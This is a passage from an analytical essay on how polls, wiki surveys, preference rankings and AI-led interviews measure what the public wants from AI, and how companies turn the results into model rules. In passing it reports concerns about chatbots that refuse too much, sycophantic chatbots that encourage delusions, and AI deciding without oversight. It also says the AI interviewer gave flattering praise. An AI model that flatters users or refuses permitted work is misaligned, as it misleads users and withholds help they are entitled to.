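None of those repeated questions was about a pause, so the news may have changed people's minds on that without changing their general view of AI. To find out, a pollster would need answers to the same question about a pause from August. Even a large gap between two polls is hard to interpret without a repeated question. In March 2025, YouGov found 37% of Americans concerned that AI could end the human race, about half of Quinnipiac's figure 18 months later. Alarm may have doubled, but Quinnipiac's "potentially threaten" is also a weaker phrase than "end", and the two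 firms questioned different people. When the wording, options, sample and date all change together, comparing the results can't show which of them mattered. Only an experiment that randomly assigns wordings within one sample can isolate the effect of the wording.

### Rating each item or choosing among them

A few months before these polls, Anthropic published a far larger one, part of a series it calls the Anthropic Public Record (Anthropic, 2026). YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over from its online panel between 1 November and 11 December 2025, with a separate sample for each state. In one question, YouGov asked what should happen to ensure that AI is developed in humanity's interest, and respondents picked their top three answers from a list. The most common choices were legal liability for AI companies that cause harm (47%), putting safety before growth (44%), independent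 watchdogs with real power (29%), and slowing AI development for safety (27%).

Anthropic's 27% is lower than the 55% who told Reuters/Ipsos that a slowdown would be good, but a top-three question measures priority, and someone can support a slowdown without putting it in their top three. If ten people all favoured liability, safety before growth, watchdogs and a slowdown, in that order, the slowdown would get 100% when they rated each measure separately and 0% when they could choose only three. It would be wrong to quote Anthropic's result as "73% don't want AI to slow down".

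The same thing may explain why only 29% chose watchdogs when 86% of Quinnipiac's respondents supported independent safety standards. The results also depend on which items are listed, because similar items split the vote. A person who wants slower development may feel that "safety before growth" already covers it. If Anthropic had left that item out, the share for slowing down would probably have been higher, even if everyone's opinions were the same.

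Anthropic used different question formats for hopes and fears in the same survey. People chose their top three hopes from a list of 17, and 48% chose curing diseases, the most common answer. If everybody had picked at random, each hope would have got about 18%. For fears, people rated their worry about each of 20 possible harms on a five-point scale. Anthropic counted everyone above the lowest point as worried, which meant 64% were worried about job loss. Anthropic warns that the two sets of numbers are not comparable, so they don't show that Americans fear for their jobs more than they hope for cures.

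Something similar happens with the risk of extinction. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, presents a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June. Of these voters, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues. "Don't care" is too strong, because a voter who can name only two issues and can't pay this month's rent may put that first even if she expects the worst from AI in 20 years. When Public First asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries about their top concerns for the next five years, just over a third included AI development, according to GZERO Media (2026). The longer horizon may have raised the share, though the countries and the list were different too.

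The better format for setting safety requirements depends on whether the requirements compete. A parliament can both make companies liable and set up a watchdog, so ratings are a reasonable guide to what people would accept. A regulator with six inspectors has to decide what they check first, and ratings help little with that because people can rate many goals highly. In the AP-NORC poll, for example, protecting workers scored about as high as human control, and most people also rated the environment and economic growth as highly important.

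### A poll on superhuman AI

The polls so far mostly asked about "AI" in general. The Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause since 2023, commissioned one about systems that don't exist yet, reported in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The firm surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, reaching them by text message and through a panel, and weighted the answers to match the national population. Respondents first read short descriptions of terms such as "expert-level AI" and "superhuman AI".

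The main result of *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) is that 64% of respondents thought nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it is proven safe and controllable. For expert-level AI, 57% held one of these views, with 40% wanting a halt until there was proof and 17% wanting it never to be developed. Only 5% wanted either technology as quickly as possible. Slow, heavily regulated development was favoured by 73%, and 64% wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe.

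The same people answered both questions, so their views on the two kinds of AI can be compared fairly directly. Caution was only seven points higher for superhuman systems than for expert-level ones. The 64% support for a pause is harder to interpret. Public First found 48% a year later, after weeks of alarming news, so the condition "until proven safe" probably accounts for much of the 64%. Hardly anyone wants a machine that might be unsafe, and respondents didn't have to decide what would count as proof or how many years they would wait for it. The result is good evidence that people are uneasy about the current pace, but weaker evidence that they support any particular law.

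### Polls outside the United States

Public First asked more than 2,000 people in each of six countries its question about a pause, on the same days. IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report, reports that 45% to 51% in each country supported a pause and 31% to 40% supported continuing. Support for a pause was lowest in Germany and highest in the UK, with Canada, France, Spain and the US in between, according to the Romanian broadcaster Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. Support for halting development therefore varied by about 6 points between countries that got the same question, but by 18 points between Americans who got Public First's question and those who got Quinnipiac's. In several of the six countries, a majority also accepted falling behind other nations if that meant a safer approach.

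YouGov's older poll, *Where do Europeans stand on artificial intelligence*, found a similar result in seven EU countries in 2025. Depending on the country, 55% to 73% of respondents said that effective regulation mattered more than encouraging development.

Harm that AI has already done doesn't seem to explain why Europeans hold these views. *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) reports on a nine-country survey in which 35% of people in continental Europe said AI already harms society, against 46% in Britain and 50% in the US. People who see little harm today may still want a pause as a precaution. But 41% to 45% of respondents in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary were neutral or unsure about AI's merits, so many Europeans who choose a pause may not hold that view firmly.

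International polls can make public feeling about AI look either positive or negative. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reports that in 34 of the 37 countries where Gallup polled, more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones. In spring 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries whether AI's growing presence in daily life made them more excited or more concerned. Futurism reported that "more excited" was not the most common answer in any of them. The two polls covered different sets of countries, but both results could be true of the same country. A student who likes her chatbot, for example, may feel positive about AI and still be uneasy about how much of her day it is taking up.

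### Wishes about the system itself

None of the ten questions in the table is about how an AI system should behave. AP-NORC's question on human control comes closest, but it is about the government's job and doesn't define "human control".

A rare exception appears in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) by the AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. The institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 and found that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. An inspector can test for an off switch, though the result leaves open who may use it. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the March edition of Quinnipiac University's poll, reported a related finding, that 81% wanted AI and a human to read medical scans together. That wish is more about how a hospital uses the system than about the system itself.

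People's worries about AI don't establish how they want it to behave, because different worries call for different behavior. When Quinnipiac asked in September which concerned them more, 52% of Americans named humans using AI to do harm and 33% named autonomous AI agents. Anthropic's respondents also mentioned criminal use, surveillance and terrorism more often than AI "going rogue". A developer who takes misuse seriously will build a system that refuses some of its user's orders, while one who takes autonomous agents seriously will want a system that reliably does as its operators say. Most people presumably want some of each, but developers can't tell from the number of people who hold each worry which should take priority when they conflict.

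Pollsters probably neglect such questions because news organisations pay for many of the polls and want stories about elections and Congress. Questions about behaviour also need a short scenario, which takes interview time. Closed questions could still cover behaviour. A pollster could describe the invoice agent and explain that stopping it halfway leaves some suppliers unpaid. The pollster could then ask what the agent should do when a clerk tells it to stop, and offer four answers: stop at once, finish the current payment first, check with a manager, or "not sure".

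## Asking people to rank safety statements and model responses

National polls seldom cover how an AI system should behave, so they give developers little guidance. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, took part in two exercises designed to be more useful. In 2023, a thousand Americans voted on short statements about making AI safe. In 2025, people in 19 countries ranked chatbot responses, and OpenAI compared their rankings with its rules for its models.

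### Voting on pairs of statements

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes the earlier exercise. The Project, an organisation that looks for ways to involve the public in decisions about technology, recruited a group of 1,000 people that matched the US population on age, gender, income and region. Over two weeks in June 2023, participants said what they wanted to ensure by completing a sentence that began "When it comes to making AI safe for the public".

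They did this on All Our Ideas, a website that shows two possible endings side by side, records which one the participant prefers, and then shows another pair. Participants can vote as often as they like and add their own endings for later participants to vote on. Salganik and Levy (2015), in *Wiki Surveys*, call this design a *wiki survey* because participants write part of it, much as volunteers write Wikipedia.

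The organisers wanted to know for which risks developers should build evaluations, which are tests of how a model behaves. They wrote 92 statements, such as that a language model should not pretend to be human. Participants added another 44 that moderators approved. The table paraphrases the five highest-scoring and five lowest-scoring of the 136 statements. Participants wrote all of the top five.

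| Score | What the participant wants to make sure of |
|---|---|
| 67 | People fully understand AI models, because relying too much on something they don't understand is a big worry |
| 66 | There is enough regulation to make AI good for society |
| 64 | AI can check facts, spot hate speech and planned violence, and refuse harmful questions |
| 64 | People use AI to help others, not to hurt them |
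| 63 | Nobody uses AI for subversive purposes, and its developers are open about what each part does |
| 37 | People don't get too attached to chatbots as friends or romantic partners |
| 37 | The model "does just repeat" whatever its user will agree with |
| 35 | Governments regulate AI models like nuclear weapons |
| 33 | AI models are as free to speak as people are |
| 20 | AI runs wild, without regulations or disclaimers |

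### What a score of 67 means

Suppose a statement appears in 60 contests and wins 40 of them. It has won 67% of the time, but the website would give it a score of 66, because its formula adds one imaginary win and one imaginary loss to every statement's record. With *w* wins and *l* losses, the score is

100 × (*w* + 1) / (*w* + *l* + 2)

The additions keep a new statement from reaching the top or bottom of the ranking after only a vote or two. A statement with no votes yet scores 50, and one that has won both its contests scores 75 instead of 100. The website also shows pairs with few votes more often, so that statements added late can catch up in votes. It ignores any vote that comes straight after a click on "I can't decide", because a participant in an earlier survey had kept clicking until a favourite idea came up.

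Under this formula, someone who votes 100 times has 100 times as much influence as someone who votes once. The formula also treats a win over a popular statement the same as a win over an unpopular one. Salganik and Levy avoid both problems in their own analysis by using a slower method. They estimate how much each participant values each statement, then use those estimates to calculate the chance that a randomly chosen participant would prefer a given statement to another randomly chosen statement. In the two surveys they studied, the methods gave very similar scores, with a correlation of about 0.95, but the slower one took about 36 hours of computing per survey.

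The Collective Intelligence Project says its scores are based on wins and losses, so it probably used the simple formula. If so, the votes may not have matched the population even though the 1,000 participants did, because the keenest participants cast more votes.

Small differences between scores mean little. After 60 contests, the margin of error on a score of 67 would be about 12 points, and after 1,000 contests it would still be about 3. Unless each statement appeared in thousands of contests, the order within the top five could be due to chance.

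A score also depends on what else is in the pool. Suppose a statement about testing wins 60% of votes against one about privacy and 90% against one about letting AI run wild. If those are its only rivals and it is paired with each equally often, it scores 75. Without the statement about running wild, it would score 60, even though nobody had changed their mind.

For the same reason, a low score doesn't mean that people reject a statement. Regulating AI like nuclear weapons scored 35, so voters chose it over the alternative about a third of the time, and some who chose the alternative may have liked both. The Project nevertheless concluded that Americans "categorically reject" a Wild West approach to AI, citing the statement that came last. That statement is so crude that even people who want light regulation might not vote for it. A milder statement, for example that rules should not stop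 small companies from competing, might have scored much higher.

Another low score, 37, may be due to a typing error. The statement presumably should have said that the model *doesn't* just repeat what the user will agree with, but the Project's report prints "does just repeat". If participants saw that version, the low score means they opposed flattery, not that they tolerated it.

Voting on pairs has an advantage over the top-three list in Anthropic's survey of Americans, because similar statements compete directly only when they appear in the same pair and so don't split the vote in the same way.

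### Why participants' statements did best

Organisers wrote two thirds of the statements but none of the top five. If authorship made no difference, the chance of this would be about 1 in 330.

Salganik and Levy found something similar in New York, where the mayor's office ran a wiki survey about making the city greener. The office started with 25 ideas of its own and approved 244 more from residents. Residents wrote eight of the ten highest-scoring ideas. Their ideas scored lower on average than the office's, but there were far more of them and their scores varied more, so some ended up at the top.

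Participants' statements were outnumbered in the AI exercise, so quantity can't explain why they did well. Greater variation may be part of the reason, since the clumsy grammar of the last-placed statement suggests that a participant wrote that one too. But they probably also did well because they were broad. Nearly everyone wants people to use AI to help and not to hurt, whereas only some people care whether a chatbot pretends to be human. Unfortunately, an engineer can test whether a chatbot pretends to be human much more easily than whether people use AI to help.

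Popular statements can be specific. The winning idea in New York was to keep drinking water clean by banning fracking in the city's watershed. Staff at the mayor's office told Salganik and Levy that they would have written "protect the watershed". Only the resident's version was specific enough for an official to check.

### Oversight above any single risk

The Collective Intelligence Project sorted the statements into 15 categories and averaged the scores in each. Human oversight of AI came first, followed by understanding of AI and then governance. Misuse came fourth, ahead of every other kind of risk. Risks from advanced AI, such as systems taking over, came sixth. Complaints about heavy-handed regulation came last. The Project concluded that people are more concerned about good governance than about specific risks.

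That doesn't follow from the scores. Suppose ten people each fear a different risk. Each ranks a statement about their own risk first, a statement about oversight second, and statements about the other nine risks below that. The oversight statement then beats every risk statement by nine votes to one and scores 90, although nobody considers oversight the most important thing. Oversight is useful against almost any danger, so people with different fears can all rank it highly.

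The category averages are also fragile. Only three statements were about heavy-handed regulation. If one of them was the statement that scored 20, and the other two scored 50, the average would be 40. The 15 category sizes add up to 166, so some of the 136 statements apparently count in more than one category. Even so, the high rank of oversight agrees with the polls in which large majorities wanted independent experts to test AI or set standards for it.

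Six participants who had volunteered for a further discussion then met staff from OpenAI. They talked mostly about overreliance, which covered both losing the ability to think critically and trusting a system that gets things wrong. One woman compared chatbots to GPS, which has stopped people memorising routes, and said she could see herself becoming dependent. Another participant learned only around the time of the meeting that chatbots don't generally change their weights, the numbers set during training, in response to a conversation. He had thought he could teach a chatbot new traits by talking to it. If other voters had similar misunderstandings, some of the scores reflect perceived needs that might have changed if someone had explained how chatbots work.

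OpenAI had agreed to attend this meeting and to consider and respond to the findings. In its response, it accepted that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation and a clearer explanation. It mentioned work already under way, including grants to ten teams studying "democratic inputs" to AI, and said it would advance research and partnerships in line with the Project's recommendations. It didn't commit to any particular test, rule or deadline.

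### Who decides what people can vote on

Before voting began, the organisers decided to remove statements that were duplicates, nonsense, hateful or irrelevant, or that they couldn't act on. Their example of a statement they couldn't act on is one participant's view that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI AT ALL". This participant is the sort of stakeholder Faisandier and colleagues warn engineers not to forget.

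The rule has a practical justification. The organisers wanted ideas for evaluations, and there is nothing to evaluate if nobody builds a model. OpenAI was also not going to shut down because of a survey. But a parliament could act on this statement, and the Project addressed some of its recommendations to governments. The moderators also kept the statement about nuclear weapons, although no company could carry it out alone.

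The effect was lopsided, because a statement in favour of letting AI run wild stayed in the pool and came last, which the Project treated as an important finding, but participants never got to vote on a statement against having AI at all. That statement might have done badly too, judging by the score for treating AI like nuclear weapons. But 17% of respondents in the Future of Life Institute's poll never wanted expert-level AI, which suggests that the view is not negligible. The organisers could have left the statement in, reported its score and explained why they made no recommendation about it.

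The unfinished sentence also restricted the answers. "When it comes to making AI safe for the public" prompts people to say how to make AI safe, which presupposes that there will be AI.

Participants seldom object to such limits. Salganik and Levy cite an experiment on what people value in a job. Virtually everyone chose one of the five answers when researchers offered them, but nearly 60% gave a different answer when the question was open. So if nobody complains about a missing option, an organiser can't assume that nobody wanted it.

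### Ranking a chatbot's responses

OpenAI kept tighter control of the agenda in its own study. *Collective alignment* (2025) compared the views of about 1,000 people with the company's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave. The participants lived in 19 countries, with about a third in the US, and all had to be able to read English.

Each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts, meaning messages that a user might send to a chatbot, with four responses to each. One prompt was a question about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. One response might argue for the policy, another might argue against it, a third might set out both sides, and the fourth might decline to take a view. Participants ranked the responses by preference and explained their choices. The company didn't ask them to read the Model Spec.

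OpenAI then had a reasoning model, a language model that works through a problem before answering, rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. On average, participants agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time. OpenAI probably counted agreement pair by pair, with four responses making six pairs. If so, a participant who ranked at random would agree with the ranker half the time on average, and one whose order differed only by a swap of two neighbouring responses would agree on five pairs out of six, or 83%. The average disagreement would then be slightly more than one such swap per prompt.

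The Model Spec may not fully explain this agreement. OpenAI acknowledges that it had earlier trained the ranker on data related to human preferences, so the ranker's choices may match people's whatever rules it applies. The company could check this by giving the same model no rules, or deliberately odd ones, and measuring the agreement again. OpenAI also warns that another model might interpret the Spec differently, because many of the Spec's rules are vague. One of them is that a model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the spectrum of opinion.

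Participants agreed most on being honest about uncertainty, not overstepping, and being fair and objective. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

These subjects are unsurprising given how OpenAI chose the prompts. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a later publication from the same project, lists the parts of the Model Spec that the prompts covered. OpenAI had picked principles that people could plausibly disagree about because of their values, such as being empathetic, refusing politely and not producing erotica. The list doesn't include accepting shutdown by the system's operators, so the 80% figure isn't evidence that people agree with how OpenAI keeps control of its most powerful systems.

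### From rankings to rules

OpenAI still had to work out which rules would produce people's rankings. It tried two methods, both of which focused on the largest disagreements between participants and the ranker.

In the automated method, a reasoning model looked for patterns in these disagreements and drafted changes to the Model Spec. The ranker then ranked the responses again under each draft, and OpenAI selected the drafts that brought the ranker's order closer to the participants'. In the other method, a researcher read the material and drafted the changes, and a reasoning model judged whether participants' written explanations supported those changes. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, such as the value people would place on recognising indirect signs of suicidal intent. But no researcher can read the hundreds of thousands of rankings that a larger exercise would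 produce.

Both methods involve guesswork. Someone who ranks the balanced answer about basic income first may want balance on every political question, or only on those where economists disagree. They may also have preferred that answer because it was the best written. OpenAI didn't show participants the rules it had inferred, so it couldn't find out whether participants would accept them. The company lists this among the study's limits, and adds that its heavy use of automation may make the process seem less legitimate.

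OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals, considering safety policy, planned product changes and risks that the rankings couldn't reveal. Some proposals only clarified an existing principle, while others changed one. OpenAI says it was less likely to accept changes to rules with more authority in the Model Spec. The hard safety rules, which neither users nor developers can override, have the most authority.

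OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary, quotes one of the changes OpenAI adopted. The Model Spec had allowed "general" persuasive political content, provided it didn't exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The new version allows content for a broad or unspecified audience on the same condition, and names politicians, parties and campaigns as permitted subjects, so a user who asks for a speech against a particular senator should now get one.

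OpenAI held back two other proposals, according to both that summary and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). Many participants favoured more tailored political content, which OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting voters individually on a large scale. A large share also wanted models to write erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI already intended to allow this, but wanted to do more research and product work on safeguards first.

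The refusal to allow tailored political content seems reasonable. A participant might see a letter that persuades one worried pensioner to support a local bus service, and rank it first because it is a good letter. But a rule that allowed this letter would also let a campaign write a different one to each of five million voters, playing on whatever worries each voter most. Participants judged single responses, so they had no reason to think about this. OpenAI concedes that participants didn't weigh trade-offs between principles, such as the one between allowing erotica and keeping children safe. Their rankings show which response they liked in one conversation, and they might well want a different rule for everyone.

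That also makes it easy for the company to overrule them. The adopted change clarified something the Model Spec already allowed, while the proposal on tailored content would have removed a restriction OpenAI wanted to keep. Participants had no vote on either decision.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes more fully who writes the rules. Any employee can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final text. Public feedback is one of four regular sources of changes, along with problems that staff notice, new policies, and new products or capabilities. OpenAI says many changes since 2024 came from public feedback, which includes online forms and published criticism as well as organised studies. We can't tell from this account how much the public shaped the version that OpenAI published in October 2026.

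### Asking people for their criteria

Besides ranking responses, participants in the 2025 study rated six ready-made criteria for a good response to each prompt, on a scale from −10 (something to avoid) to +10 (something to do), and could add criteria of their own. Hitzig and colleagues published the results in January 2026 as CoVal, a dataset of about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. They had first used language models to remove criteria that were irrelevant, unclear or contradictory, such as a demand to be neutral and take one side.

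Unlike in the 2023 exercise, participants didn't vote on criteria that others had added, but an added criterion could still carry a lot of weight. When Hitzig and colleagues score a response, they multiply each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rate at 5 on average counts for 5 × 2 = 10, the same as a criterion that one person wrote and rated at 10. Hitzig and colleagues don't claim that this is the best formula, and they released the full data partly so that others could try alternatives.

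They also made a shorter version, CoVal-core, with up to four highly rated criteria for each prompt, meant to be compatible with each other. This can hide disagreements. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion in the full dataset was to include relevant Islamic context, and another was to avoid religious commentary unless the user asked for it. The core version contains neither, so a developer who used only CoVal-core wouldn't know that religion was an issue.

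The remaining criteria are not always compatible either. In one prompt, a parent asked for help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. The core criteria require a neutral tone without personal opinions, but also a statement that same-sex relationships are morally as legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many religious parents would not consider that statement neutral. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects their participants' dominant views.

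To test whether the criteria predict what people prefer, they asked 982 people, including 685 from the original study, to rank new responses to 140 of the prompts. When two responses had different scores, individuals preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores predicted the group's combined ranking better, ordering about 75% of pairs correctly.

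Group preferences are easier to predict than individual ones because individual differences cancel out. If 60% of people prefer one response to another, a score that favours the more popular response matches the majority preference but is wrong for 40% of individuals. A model trained to satisfy these criteria would therefore please the average participant much more reliably than any particular user.

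The criteria seem to capture some concern about harm. When Hitzig and colleagues scored five versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 models, an internal version that complies more often with potentially harmful requests scored lowest. They caution that a higher score isn't always better, because some criteria may conflict with principles such as safety or intellectual freedom.

### Training a model on the public's principles

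Anthropic linked votes to a chatbot's behaviour more directly in Collective Constitutional AI, an experiment it also ran with the Collective Intelligence Project in 2023. About 1,000 Americans proposed principles for the chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. They could agree with a principle, disagree with it or pass, so a principle couldn't lose just because it appeared beside a more popular one.

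The organisers turned the principles with broad support into a "constitution", a list that a model learns to follow during training. Anthropic then trained one small model on this list and another on principles its own staff chose. The two did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the model trained on the public's list showed less bias on a test of social stereotypes. Anthropic could make this comparison because only the principles differed. OpenAI's studies didn't include a comparable test, so they can't show how a model would have behaved if the company had adopted everything its participants wanted.

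## Open questions and interviews conducted by AI

Votes and rankings show what people think of the options they are given, while open questions can bring up wishes that no organiser thought to list. But somebody has to read the answers, which makes large interview studies slow and expensive. Language models have made these studies much cheaper, because a model can conduct the interviews and sort the results.

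Over one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to be interviewed about AI by a version of its chatbot, Claude. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports on 80,508 interviews, in 70 languages, with people in 159 countries. Anthropic explains that its researchers set the goals of such a study and Claude drafts questions for them to revise. Claude also makes up follow-up questions during each interview, based on the person's answers.

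Three participants posted their interviews online, under the titles *anthropic research subject #80,508*, *Interview with Claude* (2025) and *what the ai*. The main questions came in the same order each time:

1. What did you last use an AI chatbot for?
2. If you had a magic wand and AI could help with anything in your life, what would you choose?
3. What would that make possible for you?
4. When has AI felt like a step towards that vision?
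5. Could people develop AI in ways that would go against your vision or your values?
6. Why would that go against your vision?
7. Can you say more about something you mentioned earlier?
8. Is there anything else we should understand?

None of these questions is about how an AI system should behave or which safety measures people want. Safety came up only if participants raised it themselves, and question 5 was their main opportunity to do so.

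The most common hope was "professional excellence" (18.8%), which meant handing routine tasks to AI and doing better work. Only 9.4% mainly wanted AI to solve social problems such as disease or poverty, perhaps because question 2 was about the participant's own life. Concerns about jobs and the economy were mentioned by 22.3% of people, and 16.3% feared that people would lose the ability to think for themselves. The table shows the concerns most closely related to safety.

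| Concern | Share | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliability | 26.7% | Invented facts, fake citations, time spent checking |
| Loss of autonomy | 21.9% | AI deciding without oversight, people becoming passive |
| Weak governance | 14.7% | Missing laws, nobody liable for harm |
| Misinformation | 13.6% | Deepfakes, propaganda |
| Malicious use | 13.0% | Fraud, cyberattacks, weapons |
| Too much restriction | 11.7% | Excessive safety measures, blocked legitimate uses |
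| Sycophancy | 10.8% | AI that agrees too readily and encourages delusions |
| Existential risk | 6.7% | Uncontrollable or misaligned AI, extinction |

Someone who worries about AI making decisions without oversight counts under autonomy, so the 6.7% isn't the share who care about human control. A developer could act on complaints about both restriction (a chatbot that refuses too much) and sycophancy (one that goes along too easily), though the two may look like opposites. For example, a chatbot can help a novelist write a murder scene and still tell her that the plot doesn't work.

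### How Claude turned conversations into percentages

Claude assigned each person one main hope but could record any number of concerns. People had 2.3 concerns on average, and about 11% had none.

The percentages depend on which part of the interview Claude looked at. The 26.7% for unreliability comes from answers to question 5. When Claude searched whole interviews for people who found AI too unreliable to help with decisions, it found 37%, most of whom had experienced the problem themselves. Other concerns may also have come up outside question 5. *what the ai* mentions sycophantic chatbots only at question 8. So does *anthropic research subject #80,508*, which describes how a chatbot fed a spiral of insecurity during a stressful period. Three volunteers can't show how common this was, but if many people saved such stories for the end, the 10.8% figure for sycophancy is too low.

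Coding by a language model is about as consistent as coding by people, judging by *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, the analysis of 1,500 written answers from the PRISM survey. It measures agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

where *a* is the share of cases on which two coders agree and *c* is the share on which they would agree by chance. Coders who would agree on 80% of cases by chance, and actually agree on 90%, have a kappa of 0.5. Two people working independently reached 0.49, and a person and a model reached 0.55 on the same answers. However, the model found more values in each answer than the person did, so its totals were higher. If Claude has the same habit, some of Anthropic's percentages are too high.

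Sorting also discards the detail that makes interviews worthwhile. *anthropic research subject #80,508* criticizes tools that rewrite a user's prompt before acting on it. A developer could turn that complaint into a requirement an inspector can check, such as showing the user every rewritten prompt. Pollsters are unlikely to have put this complaint on a list, and Anthropic probably counted it as another mention of autonomy.

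### From automated email to time with family

Many people first asked for help with work and then talked about something else. In Anthropic's example, someone wanted to automate email and, when the interviewer asked why, said they wanted more time with family. One office worker in Colombia said AI had let them cook with their mother the previous Tuesday instead of finishing tasks. Overall, 11.1% of people mainly wanted AI to free up time for their private lives.

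Anthropic takes the later answer to be the real wish. The transcripts give some support for this, because the interviewer usually let people supply the content. The respondent who wrote *what the ai* wanted help with the technical side of 3D modelling. When asked about the "larger hope" behind that, they said they wanted to work on their own video games more often, which the question had not suggested.

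At other times the interviewer proposed the answer. In *Interview with Claude*, the participant, a visual effects artist, wanted an assistant that would keep a calendar and buy groceries. The interviewer replied that the "deeper goal" seemed to be freeing up mental bandwidth for work that mattered, and asked whether that sounded right. The artist said, "Yeah." The artist had already talked about worrying less over forgotten tasks, so this was mostly a fair summary, but people who tend to agree with whatever they hear would have said yes to a poor one too. Even the neutral version of the question implies that a larger hope exists, which makes it awkward for participants to say that they only want to avoid a chore.

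The wish for family time is probably genuine. But most people, if asked often enough why they want something, will end up naming family, health or money, whatever product they started with. The result is therefore less informative about AI than it seems. It is also harder to use as a requirement, because an engineer can test whether an agent sends emails without approval but not whether it improves family life.

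Knowing a person's larger wish makes it easier to notice when granting the smaller one hasn't helped. An email tool, for example, can do what the user first asked for but defeat the purpose by leading to more email. Nearly a fifth of participants said that AI's time savings were partly an illusion, and almost all of those who said this spoke from experience. A French freelancer said that people had to run faster to stay in place.

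Anthropic could test whether the later answers last by asking the same people again without the follow-up questions. *anthropic research subject #80,508* reports little change in its writer's views after three months, but the writer had just reread the transcript.

### Interviews that change opinions

*An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys* (Austin, Hohe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI interviewer affects what people say afterwards. The experiment, led from Ohio State University, randomly assigned 2,243 Americans to different questionnaires about immigration and import tariffs. Some answered only closed questions. Others answered them and then either explained their position in writing or discussed it with an AI interviewer. Another group did the interview first.

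People wrote more than twice as many words with the interviewer as they did in response to a fixed "why" question. They also gave about 0.75 more reasons per person on immigration and 0.63 more on tariffs.

The interview also changed some answers to closed questions. People who had the interview first were more supportive of letting undocumented immigrants stay, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, but their views on tariffs were no different. Only this group read a sentence asking for a summary now that they had thought the issue through, which may have contributed to the change.

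People answered the closed questions again near the end of the survey. Those interviewed after their first answer were more likely to change it than people who had no follow-up, by 13 percentage points on immigration and 8 on tariffs. For people asked only a plain "why" question, the increases were 6 and 3 percentage points, though the 3-point increase could be due to chance. The interviews also made answers more extreme, but only by about 0.05 points on average, and the plain question had a similar effect on answers about immigration. Having to give reasons may therefore matter as much as who asks for them.

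The interviewer departed from its instructions in about half of the interviews, nearly always by asking two questions at once. It corrected people in roughly 6% of interviews and pushed back in 5%. Austin and colleagues think even these two figures may be too high.

Opinions on AI may well be easier to shift than opinions on immigration, which most Americans have heard argued about for years. Zaller and Feldman's theory would explain the changes, since an interview brings more considerations to mind. But the interviewer was instructed to draw out people's reasons, not to brief them on the facts or opposing arguments, so the later answer isn't necessarily a considered preference. Austin and colleagues say there is no clear way to decide which answer is the true attitude.

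### Hopes first, and a company asking

Anthropic's interviewer asked people about their hopes before their concerns, and then asked what would go against those hopes. This encourages people to name dangers related to what they have just wished for. Someone who wants a chatbot for comfort will think of dependence, and someone who wants help with art will think of machines replacing artists.

Anthropic acknowledges that the order of the questions may have made people dwell on the positive side and on conflicts between hopes and fears, and that some people may have made less effort by the time they reached the concerns. But it argues that the order can't explain everything, because an effect of order should make the links between hopes and fears about equally strong. People who valued emotional support were three times as likely as others to fear dependence, while for other pairs of hopes and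 fears the ratio was as low as 1.6.

That argument isn't convincing. The question is about threats to a particular vision, and some visions have a more obvious threat than others, so one would expect unequal links. Anthropic could settle the matter by asking a random half of participants about their concerns first.

Anthropic also has an interest in the results. It recruited its own customers, had its own product interview them and code their answers, and found that 67% viewed AI positively. It uses the findings to shape Claude and shares them with policymakers. People who distrust AI companies are less likely to have a Claude account, and in Anthropic's separate survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, only 15% trusted these companies to decide how AI is developed and used. The interviewer also praised participants freely, telling one that an answer was "beautifully articulated". Human interviewers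 usually learn to avoid such praise because it shows people which answers are welcome.

There is little sign that Anthropic hid criticism. It published a complaint that Claude had reinforced a user's distorted view of their family, and the visual effects artist felt free to tell the company that it didn't know everything. The larger worry is that the interviews left people out. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), a second report on the same interviews, warns that the participants were users of personal accounts who chose to respond. It also says that researchers should check the findings with structured surveys, because the counts include only what people happened to mention.

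### Naming extinction and rating it

The 6.7% who raised existential risk does not necessarily contradict the closed polls, such as the Quinnipiac University poll in which 73% of Americans were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, because the two figures differ in almost every respect.

| | Anthropic interviews | Quinnipiac University poll |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Claude users in 159 countries who accepted an invitation | A sample of 1,202 American adults |
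| Date | December 2025 | September 2026, after weeks of alarming news |
| Question | What would go against your vision or values? | How concerned are you that AI could threaten human survival? |
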